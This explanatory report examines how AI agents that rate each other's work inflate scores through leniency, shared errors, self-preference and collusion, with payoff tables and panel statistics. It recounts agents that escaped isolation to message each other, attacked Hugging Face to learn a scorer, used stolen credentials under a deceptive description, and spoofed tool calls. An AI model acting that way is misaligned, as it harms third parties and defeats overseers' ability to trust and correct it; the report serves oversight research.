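# Collusion and mutual inflation when AI agents rate each other's work

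## Why AI agents rate each other, and what a rating has to tell us

An AI agent is a large language model that uses tools to carry out tasks with some independence. The model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. The tools let it run code, search the web, edit files and send messages, sometimes for hours without a person watching. Companies increasingly run agents in groups, where some agents judge the work of others. For example, one agent writes a program and another reviews it, or several agents submit findings and others decide which to keep.

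An LLM judge is a large language model that people use to score or compare pieces of work. A peer rating is a special case in which one agent scores the work of another agent of similar standing. It can be hard for a peer to judge impartially, because it may run on the same model as the agent it rates, and that agent may be rating it in return.

People would like to have ground truth, a correct verdict on the work reached independently of the ratings. For a claimed flaw in a program, that might be a demonstration that crashes the program, and for a long investigation, the verdict of a careful person who has read everything. Getting ground truth takes time and money, so a rating often has to stand in for it. Human oversight, meaning people's ability to see what agents have done, correct it and decide which results to trust, then depends partly on what agents report about each other. If the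 ratings are higher than the work deserves (inflation, whatever the cause), people end up trusting work they would have rejected if they had checked it. Ratings go wrong for quite different reasons, and how far oversight can rely on them depends on the reason.

### Who reads the work

Large online courses had too few staff to grade thousands of students long before AI agents needed supervision, so some had students grade each other. In *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*, Piech, Do and colleagues (2013) studied 63,199 of these peer grades from two runs of a Coursera design course. Language models make ratings much easier to collect. For *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026), working alone, collected more than 100,000 marks on student essays from twelve LLM judges, more than a panel of human markers could realistically supply.

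There is often no practical alternative to having AI agents rate each other's work. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises of which perhaps 30 to 40% were impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared software store. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the automated scorer worked. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the agents had done.

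According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the evidence consisted of more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, the records of what each agent wrote and did. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) estimates that the transcripts alone were as long as roughly 10,000 novels. The three investigators could not read all of this in six days, so they gave most of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents, often managing large trees of sub-agents, wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The work used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied.

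METR acknowledged that this affected the findings. The investigators tried to spot-check the analysis, but transcript snippets made little sense out of context, and the agents' own reports were long, hard to follow and often did not emphasize what mattered most. Some of the errors were basic, yet the investigators did not notice them for some time. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when it drew a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

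They also worried about bias. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive. METR had a second analysis agent review the episode, and it concluded that the first may have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

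GPT-5.6 Sol, which was itself under investigation, could also have deceived the investigators. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it, and nearly all the others ran on an unreleased research model. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident that it would have detected one. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that the team does not believe the model deceived them but has no way to confirm this.

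None of this makes the delegation a mistake, because METR judged that the investigation would have been infeasible without it in the time available. It also judged that a reasonable human researcher, with similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the errors. Anyone who relies on agents' verdicts is in roughly the same position, since a careful human reader would be better but is not available.

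A rater also sees only the transcript. At least 96 of the transcripts contained "spoofed" tool calls, in which the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but a more ambitious forgery would mislead even an honest rater.

Measuring how often AI readers get such things right requires ground truth, so Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, used agent logs in which human reviewers had already labelled the misbehaviour. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean logs, the strongest AI auditors caught nearly all the cases of agents cheating on a test and around 80% of the cases of agents hiding their abilities. These detection rates are good, but when misbehaviour is rare, most of the flagged logs will still be clean. If 100 logs out of 10,000 contain misbehaviour, an auditor that catches 80 of them will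 also flag 495 clean ones, so about six in seven flags are false. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet fit for settings where nearly every case must be caught. They have only begun to study whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company.

METR's analysts read other agents' conduct after the fact, but the agents in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) rated each other as part of their work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and a virtual machine each, and had them search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on whether each finding was new and valid. Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents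 that worked independently found 21.

The comparison makes the group look better than it was. The group used 27 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or less), while the independent agents used 6.5 million. Roughly half of the flaws the group found were also outside the parts of the code that Anthropic had directed the independent agents to search. Within those parts, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. They did find different flaws, though, with only 12 in common.

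The arbiter offers a check on the peer ratings because it had no findings of its own under review, which removes one motive for generosity. But it was still an agent, and if it ran on the same model as the searchers, it may have had the same blind spots, so its approval is not ground truth. Anthropic does not report how often the arbiter overruled the peers, which would have helped show how reliable the peer reviews were.

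### Quality, bias and noise

Piech and colleagues wrote down a model of a student's grade that serves equally well for agents. In a slightly more general form it is

*r* = *q* + *b* + *e*

where *r* is the rating, *q* the true quality of the work, *b* the rater's bias, and *e* noise, the accidental part that would come out differently if the same rater marked the same work again. In the students' version each grader has a single bias on an assignment, which applies to every submission that the grader marks. To describe favouritism, *b* has to change with the author.

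Noise is a smaller problem than bias because averaging reduces it. If the noise in one rating has a standard deviation (its typical size) of 10 points, the noise in the mean of nine independent ratings has a standard deviation of 10/√9, or about 3.3. But if every rater marks 10 points high, the mean is also 10 points high, however many raters there are. Biases that differ between raters partly cancel out. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bias shared by a whole panel of LLM judges remains in the panel's average, and that comparing the judges with one another will not reveal it.

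The damage a bias does depends on whether it is the same for everyone. For example, three reports might have true qualities of 80, 65 and 50 out of 100, with a pass mark of 70 and no noise in the ratings.

| Report | True quality | All marked 10 points high | Only Y favoured, by 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Y | 65 | 75 | 85 |
| Z | 50 | 60 | 50 |

Equal inflation doesn't change the order of the reports, so a person who only wants the best one still picks X, but Y now passes when it should fail. When the raters favour Y alone, Y passes and also comes first. If every mark is 10 points too high, someone who knows this can subtract 10 to get the true marks. Subtracting the average excess doesn't correct the last column. The average there is 6.7 points, and taking that from all three marks leaves Y on 78.3, still first and still above the pass mark.

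Even equal inflation preserves the ranking only while the scale has room at the top. If every score rises by 40 points, X and Y both stop at 100 and can no longer be ranked against each other.

The gap between ranking and passing also appears in practice. Sunkavalli's twelve judges agreed with human rankings about equally well, but their average marks for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000.

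Subtracting a grader's bias requires knowing it, but estimating the bias requires the true scores, and estimating the true scores requires the biases. Piech and colleagues estimated both together by assuming that biases average out to zero over many graders. On the first course, this cut the typical error to 5.40 percentage points, from 7.95 when using the median grade. But they measured that error against the average of the students' own grades on a few assignments that very many students had marked, not against the staff's grades. The result would have looked just as good if every student had marked 10 points too high. An average bias of zero is a fair guess for thousands of strangers on a course, but a much worse one for a few dozen copies of one model.

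### When a high mark pays

*Removing Bias and Incentivizing Precision in Peer-grading* (2018) models graders as choosing both their bias and their effort, whereas this report has so far treated bias as a fixed trait. Its scheme checks graders by secretly including "probe" papers in their piles, and assumes that they treat probes and ordinary papers alike. That is reasonable if a grader cannot tell them apart, but much less so if the grader recognises a friend's paper and inflates only that one.

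Once raters can choose what to report, their incentives matter, meaning what each stands to gain or lose by its report. An agent can have incentives without wanting anything in the human sense, as long as training or instructions push its behaviour towards outcomes that score higher. The ExploitGym agents, for example, went to great lengths for a score.

Economists study such situations as mechanisms. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) defines a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance turns the messages into an outcome. Ratings are such messages. In the Academy's example, a piano seller has reason to overstate what the piano is worth to her, because a slightly higher figure loses her few sales and raises the price in the rest.

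Suppose two agents, A and B, review each other's reports, and both reports have serious flaws. Each agent earns 2 points for handing in a review and 3 more if its own report passes. An agent that reviews honestly loses 1 point for the work involved, and the other agent's report is rejected. An agent that inflates its review loses nothing, and the other agent's report passes. In each cell, the first number is A's total and the second is B's.

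| | B reviews honestly | B inflates |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviews honestly** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **A inflates** | 2, 4 | 5, 5 |

In the table, if B is honest, A gets 1 for honesty and 2 for inflating. If B inflates, A gets 4 for honesty and 5 for inflating. Inflating is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so the pair ends up in the bottom right cell. That cell is a Nash equilibrium, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines as a combination of choices that no player can improve on by changing only their own. Both agents do well there at the expense of the person who relies on the reviews, who does not appear in the table.

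An operator can change these payoffs by checking a sample of reviews and fining any agent that let flawed work through. Suppose the fine averages 2 points for each inflated review. Inflating a review then saves an agent 1 point but loses it 2 on average, so honesty is each agent's best choice whatever the other does. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Mechanism design theory* calls a mechanism incentive-compatible if its structure makes truthful reporting optimal for each participant. Many mechanisms achieve this only under stated assumptions about how the other raters behave. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that a mechanism with a good equilibrium may also have worse ones.

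With the fine in place, two honest agents earn 1 point each, while two agents that both inflate earn 3 each after paying it. The payoffs now form a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than cooperation would. Here, cooperating means inflating, and the betrayal is to rate honestly. A and B would still gain by inflating if they could count on each other to do the same. The average fine has to exceed 4 points before joint inflation becomes worse for them than joint honesty. A fine between 1 and 4 points deters an agent acting alone but still leaves a pair better off colluding.

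### Causes and cures

A mark of 85 for work worth 65 looks the same whatever produced it. The possible causes are these:

- Leniency: the rater gives high marks to everyone.
- Shared error: several raters make the same mistake because their training or design is alike.
- Self-preference: the rater puts its own output above equally good work by others.
- Family preference: the rater does the same for models from its own developer or lineage.
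- Peer protection: the rater lifts a mark to spare another agent a bad consequence.
- Reciprocity: a high mark repays a high mark, or invites one.
- Tacit collusion: raters keep up a pattern that benefits the group, without any agreement or message.
- Rings: distinct raters agree to favour each other's work, for instance to build a reputation in a public registry of agents.
- Sybil identities: one party controls many apparent raters.

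Blinding hides from the rater who did the work. This removes the information that family preference, peer protection and reciprocity depend on, at least if the rater cannot recognise the author's style. It does not reduce leniency, because a lenient rater is lenient whoever did the work. It also does not stop a ring whose members have agreed on a signal to plant in their work.

A more diverse set of raters helps reduce shared error, because models with different training are less likely to miss the same flaw, and it dilutes family preference. It can backfire against Sybil identities, because fifty accounts with one owner look like a diverse panel if diversity is judged only by the number of accounts.

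Better incentives work on raters that can report honestly but gain by not doing so. Penalties don't help when a model is unable to detect a flaw. As far as anyone knows, the analysis agent that made excuses for the Hugging Face attacker had nothing to gain from it, so rewarding honesty might well have made no difference.

Verification, the comparison of some ratings with ground truth, can expose inflation from any of these causes without anyone having to guess the motive. But people use ratings because ground truth is scarce. METR's investigators had six days, full transcripts and a cooperative company, and they still found it hard to check more than a little of what their agents told them.

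## Lenient raters and shared mistakes

A rater with no incentive to mislead anyone can still give marks that are too high. It may be lenient with everyone, or it may miss the same flaw that the author missed. It helps to know how large these errors are before suspecting deliberate inflation.

### Leniency

Proving that a rater is lenient usually requires knowing the correct marks. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, avoided this by defining each mark by rank. They asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate how well the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies had performed in 2024, with a 5 meaning the best 20% of these executives and a 1 the worst 20%. Accurate ratings would therefore give a 1 to a fifth of the executives, whichever ones they were. GPT-5-mini gave a 1 to only about 0.2%, or one executive in 500, and a 2 to another 3.4%.

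When Rilke and Sliwka listed five executives in each prompt instead of one, so that the model could compare them, the share in the bottom category rose only to 0.8%, and the average mark went up. Human managers also avoid the lowest marks. Rilke and Sliwka suspect that models learn to avoid them from their training text, where writing about business leaders is mostly favourable, but they did not test this.

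The leniency weakened when the standard was clearer. In a second study, GPT-5-mini wrote job applications at five set levels of quality, and a separate copy of the model rated them. On a scale from "Unsatisfactory" to "Outstanding", the rater usually gave the worst applications a 2 or a 3. When the marks were defined by rank and each prompt contained five applications, it put roughly a fifth of them in each category. That result may overstate how well the model rates applications, since both copies probably used the same criteria for a bad one.

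In a third study the leniency vanished. Crowdworkers had typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images. The rater saw how a worker did on ten of them, along with the average and spread for all workers. GPT-5-mini's ratings, out of 100, almost perfectly fit the formula

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × (percentage correct on the ten images)

A worker who matched the overall average of 42.5% would get a rating of 42.5. One who typed only 3 of the 10 correctly would get about 36, which is sensible because a bad result on ten images is partly bad luck. Human supervisors with the same information added nearly 10 points when they knew the rating would set the worker's bonus, while GPT-5-mini added none.

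So this model's leniency looks more like a default that takes over when the standard is vague than like kindness. People also most need ratings when the standard is vague, because an operator who can count or test the results of some work has little reason to ask another agent for its opinion. Whether a long report is sound is closer to the question about chief executives. Still, this is one small model rating people, and other models may be stricter with each other.

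### Votes on Moltbook

A much larger set of ratings comes from Moltbook, a social network on which every account belongs to an AI agent. Agents can vote posts and comments up or down, and they build up a reputation score called karma. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments collected over 40 days in early 2026. The posts had received 3,156,630 upvotes and 19,340 downvotes, a ratio of 163 to 1, and the comments 851,483 upvotes and 1,084 downvotes. On Reddit, whose design Moltbook copies, downvotes typically make up 10 to 20% of all votes.

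This is probably because agents rarely voted at all, not because they were extremely lenient. Agents on Moltbook mostly work through a checklist that they download from the site every 30 minutes, and voting was not on it for most of the period. About 97% of comments received no upvotes either.

The checklist explains why there were so few votes better than it explains why nearly all of them were upvotes. Agents rarely expressed disapproval in the comments either, even though the site's general guidance encouraged them to correct wrong posts as well as upvote helpful ones. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a program to classify how each reply related to the message it answered. It classified 34% of replies as supporting the message and 0.01% as contradicting it. Most of the rest had no argumentative connection to it. The ten accounts that posted the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material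 received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. On balance, the agents seem reluctant to criticise, although the vote counts alone would be weak evidence for this.

In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) draw a more hopeful conclusion. In a sample of 3,050 posts, they found a correlation of 0.43 between an agent's karma and its follower count. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) They call karma "a robust indicator of agent-native trust", reasoning that agents follow those with a good record.

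Zerhoudi and colleagues examined over 100,000 profiles and found the same correlation to be 0.001. Their larger dataset doesn't quite settle the matter, because a few unusual accounts can distort a correlation. One agent, for example, had 235,000 karma and only four posts. Even if 0.43 is right for ordinary agents, it is weak evidence of trust, because an agent that many others see will tend to gain both karma and followers, whatever the quality of its posts. Ting and colleagues did not compare karma with the accuracy of anything the agents wrote, and without that comparison a high score is no reason to rely on an agent's work.

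### Twelve models mark each other

*Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) compared peer ratings with ground truth, which does not exist for chief executives or Moltbook posts. Twelve models from nine companies each wrote 35 questions, 420 in total. Every model answered all 420 questions and then marked every answer from 1 to 10. Excluding the marks that models gave themselves, this produced 12 × 420 × 11 = 55,440 judgments. In the main version, the answers came in random order and without names. Nothing depended on the marks, so the models had no reason to distort them.

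The 420 questions had no official answers, so Margalit and colleagues repeated the marking on two existing tests. They used 264 questions from TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat popular falsehoods, and 611 school-level maths problems from GSM8K. A model's average mark from its peers correlated with its true accuracy at *r* = 0.904 on TruthfulQA and 0.873 on GSM8K. The marks that models gave their own answers correlated much less strongly with accuracy, at 0.538 on TruthfulQA.

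Peers with nothing to gain can therefore rank each other well, at least on questions with definite answers. But a correlation can't detect inflation, since adding 2 points to every mark would leave it unchanged. This one also compares 12 averages, each of thousands of marks, so many of the errors on single answers cancel out.

The results were weaker for single answers. One team member marked a sample of answers to the models' own questions by hand, and across 540 of them these marks correlated with the peers' average marks at 0.520. Some of the gap may come from errors in the human marking, and the questions were often open-ended. But an operator usually has to decide whether to accept a particular piece of work, and 0.520 is more relevant to that decision than 0.904.

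The models also differed a good deal in severity. Those that earned higher marks tended to give lower ones (*r* = −0.685), partly because the best model is the only rater that never marks the best model's answers. Correcting for severity barely changed the ranking, and the top five stayed in the same order. But every model had marked every other model, so a generous rater raised nearly everyone's marks. When a piece of work has only one or two reviewers, as is common, having a generous one matters a lot.

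Eleven of the faulty answers in the human's sample accepted the same false premise about a conference. Each question had only twelve answers, so nearly every model seems to have accepted it. A model that has accepted a false premise is poorly equipped to mark down another model for doing the same.

### How many raters is a panel worth?

Suppose three agents review a program, and each misses 10% of the serious flaws. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same flaw only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if half of each agent's misses come from a blind spot all three share, 5% of the flaws get past everyone. That is fifty times as many, even though each agent still misses only 10% on its own.

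Statisticians have a standard way to express this loss. Let *n* raters mark the same work, and let each rater's error (its mark minus the true quality) have variance σ², the square of the standard deviation. Let ρ be the correlation between any two raters' errors. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of raters. There are *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum of the errors by *n* to get their mean divides the variance by *n*², so

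variance of the mean error = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = (σ² / *n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

With *m* independent raters the variance would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent raters that would be just as precise as the panel:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 12 raters have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.3, the raters are equivalent to 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.3) = 12 / 4.3, or about 2.8, independent raters. If each rater's error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the error of their mean rating has a standard deviation of 6.0 points, compared with 2.9 points for 12 independent raters.

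| Error correlation ρ | 3 raters | 12 raters | 100 raters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 100.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Averaging doesn't remove the error that raters share, so a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent raters, where ρ is the correlation between the raters' errors. At ρ = 0.3, going from 12 raters to 100 adds the equivalent of about half an independent rater.

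The formula assumes that all pairs of raters are equally correlated. According to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), it gives the exact loss of precision only if all the raters' errors also have the same variance. The formula doesn't account for leniency at all, because a bias that is the same in every mark doesn't affect ρ.

A high effective number can mislead in another way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, altered the answer key for a panel of ten judges so that one group of judges was often wrong together. As they altered more answers, the average correlation between judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, so the panel looked more independent by the usual measure. But about a fifth of the decisions with the strongest majorities were now wrong.

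### Agreement is not shared error

It is tempting to estimate ρ by checking how closely the raters' scores agree. This doesn't work, because good raters also agree when they are right. Suppose the true quality of the work has a standard deviation of 20 points and each rater's error one of 10, with errors unrelated to quality. The correlation between two raters' scores is then

(20² + ρ × 10²) / (20² + 10²)

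This is already 0.80 when the raters share no mistakes (ρ = 0), and it rises only to 0.86 when ρ = 0.3. In *Agents-as-Peers*, two judges' scores correlated at 0.609 on average. With that value, the formula would make the 12 models equivalent to 1.6 independent raters. That is probably far too pessimistic, since much of their agreement was about which answers were good. Measuring how much of it was shared error requires knowing the correct marks.

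The same problem arises with right and wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. Their measure of similarity, CAPA, therefore subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show, so a value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the simpler approach of leaving out the cases in which both models are right.

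### How alike the mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of shared mistakes. It compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

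Picking at random is a generous baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but shared mistakes still clearly affected ratings. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others, it consistently overrated models less accurate than itself, because it counted any mistake they shared with it as correct. It also underrated more accurate models by marking them wrong on questions that they got right and it got wrong. Shared errors therefore inflate the marks of work containing mistakes the rater would have made, as well as making an average less precise.

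Goel and colleagues found the same pattern with judges that read free-text answers. Nine judge models marked answers to 8,707 difficult exam questions without seeing an answer key. Judges tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Those models might simply have been more accurate, but when Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

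Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared mistakes weaken a panel of AI judges. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Shuffling each judge's errors among pairs of similar difficulty reduced the correlation to 0.06, so difficulty explains little of it.

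The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The panel agreed unanimously on 319 items and was wrong on 9.1% of them, so an operator would be seriously mistaken to treat its unanimous verdicts as near-certain.

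Using judges from different companies reduced shared errors less than one might hope. The most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. People also share errors, though less than the models do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4 and 6 independent ones, depending on the dataset. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the answer key is itself the majority vote of human annotators.

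Several of Kohli's models are now old, but Hossain and colleagues tested newer ones, comparing leading commercial models with five small open-weight models. The judges chose the better response in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a general benchmark for judges, and 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The correlations and effective numbers in the table are for RewardBench.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority correct, RewardBench | Majority correct, PKU-SafeRLHF |
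|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% | 68% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90% | 67% |
| Five small models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 71% | 69% |
| All eleven | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% | 71% |

The three strongest judges came from three different companies, but together they were equivalent to less than one and a half independent judges. They made few errors on RewardBench, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The small models were more independent but much less accurate. An operator would clearly prefer the strong panel for work like RewardBench, so greater independence doesn't always make up for lower accuracy. On the safety pairs, where the strong models lost most of their advantage, the mixed panel did slightly better than the other panels.

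Panels made up of copies of one model are even worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for panels of Qwen3 copies and 0.66 to 0.71 for panels of MiniMax copies. By the formula, twelve raters would be worth about 1.05 independent raters for Qwen3 and 1.4 for MiniMax. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median mark of several judges did not clearly beat the most accurate single judge on any of seven test sets.

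All these tests have short answers and an answer key. Nobody has measured ρ as carefully for agents that review long reports or large programs. It could be lower there because such work can go wrong in more ways, but Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents give some reason to doubt that it is.

### Agents that make the same choices

In one experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time. Each could give its branch (its separate copy of the code) any name, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In another, Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, and several agents in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group of agents each had to build something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself.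 The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Choosing the same title does no harm, but an agent with the same habits as the author may find the author's choices natural and not question them. Its review is then likely to miss the bad ones. Anthropic expects agents to be less uniform outside the laboratory, where they have different instructions and histories and don't all run on its model, Claude.

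Even different models sometimes write the same questions. The 12 models in *Agents-as-Peers* wrote 420 questions, but Margalit and colleagues counted only 346 distinct tasks among them. Six of the models wrote the same puzzle about machines that make widgets, word for word, and five asked for the capital of Australia.

### Paying for honesty

Fines for inflated reviews may help if reviewers miss flaws because they skim the work. A reviewer that expects a fine has reason to run the program as well as read it. But in the example of the three reviewers, 5% of the flaws are ones that all three are unable to see. Each reviewer honestly reports that it found nothing wrong, so a larger reward for honesty wouldn't help. Rewarding reviewers for agreeing with each other would be worse, since they already agree when they all miss the same flaw. To catch that 5%, the operator needs ground truth or a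 reviewer with different blind spots.

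## Preference for one's own work and for related models

A rater with self-preference raises its own marks, unlike a lenient rater, which raises everyone's. In the formula *r* = *q* + *b* + *e*, the bias *b* is larger when the rater is also the author (self-preference) or when the author is a related model (family preference). Research on both expanded rapidly with papers such as *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), which found that the better a model recognised its own text, the more strongly it favoured it.

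When every agent in a group runs on the same model, a copy of the author reviews each report. Self-preference therefore applies to every review, even if the operator sensibly stops agents from grading their own reports.

### Why a high own-win rate proves nothing

A model that picks its own answers more often than another model does is not necessarily more biased, because its answers may be better. Suppose models A and B each compare their own answers with a rival's on 100 questions. A picks its own 72 times, and B picks its own 35 times. Careful human reviewers then find that A's answers were better on 70 questions and B's on 20. A picked its own answers 2 more times than the reviewers did, while B picked its own 15 more times.

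*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama chose its own 50.0% of the time. A "gold judge" made up of three other models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Measured against that judge, Qwen underrated its own answers by 2.2 percentage points and Llama overrated its own by 4.5, although the win rates alone would suggest that Qwen was more biased.

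Chen and colleagues call this difference the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. They assume that an unbiased judge picks the judge's own answer with probability σ(δ), where δ is the quality of that answer minus the quality of the rival's, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. A bias *b* adds to the quality gap, so

DBG = average of [σ(δ + *b*) − σ(δ)]

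This removes most, but not all, of the effect of quality. With *b* = 0.5, two equally good answers (δ = 0) give a DBG of 12 points. If the judge's answer is far better (δ = 3), the same bias adds only 2 points, because that answer would have won nearly every comparison anyway. DBG scores are therefore only comparable between judges whose rivals were similarly close to them in quality. The gold judge is also imperfect, agreeing with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons.

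Guessing is a bigger problem. If a weak model's answers deserve to win 5% of the time and it judges by tossing a coin, it will pick its own answers 50% of the time. Its DBG will be 45 points, even though it has no preference for its own answers.

### Comparing one wrong answer with another

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that, on questions with known answers, much of the self-preference of strong models was deserved because their answers were better. The undeserved part appeared especially on questions the judge itself had got wrong, which are also the questions on which a judge is most likely to be guessing.

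Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, use a control group to separate guessing from preference. They take the questions on which the judge's own answer is worse than a rival's and measure how often the judge still votes for its own. Then they replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that is also worse than the rival's, and measure how often the judge votes for that. They call this second rate the Evaluator Quality Baseline and count only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

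For example, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers to maths problems 54% of the time. It also voted for other models' wrong answers about 34% of the time, and subtracting this baseline leaves 20 points of self-preference. These figures come from only 20 problems. Roytburg and colleagues used the same kind of baseline to repeat experiments from four earlier studies, with 37,448 pairs of answers. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method would have reported, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. GPT-4, which featured in the 2024 work on self-recognition, judged its own inferior news summaries more harshly than those of other models.

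The baseline also reverses a finding about model size. Chen and colleagues had found that larger models were less biased: in one comparison the DBG score fell from 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 2.1 for one with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Roytburg and colleagues tested the same series on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests:

| Qwen2.5 judge | Votes for its own worse answer | Left after subtracting the baseline |
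|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest model's judgements were close to random, which can look like severe self-preference unless one also checks how it treats other models' bad answers. The larger models made fewer mistakes, but a bigger share of their mistakes favoured their own answers.

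The control may not be quite fair, because a judge that has a fact wrong will rate its own wrong answer above another model's different wrong answer, which would be a factual error rather than favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise.

### Regression, and a task without any writing

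Regression is meant to control for quality. It predicts each score from the quality of the work and whether the judge wrote it, and the effect of authorship is the estimate of self-preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses human ratings as the measure of quality, which assumes that people and the judge have the same tastes apart from self-preference. If a judge likes long answers and also writes them, while people are indifferent to length, the regression will show self-preference even if the judge would have scored anyone else's long answer just as generously.

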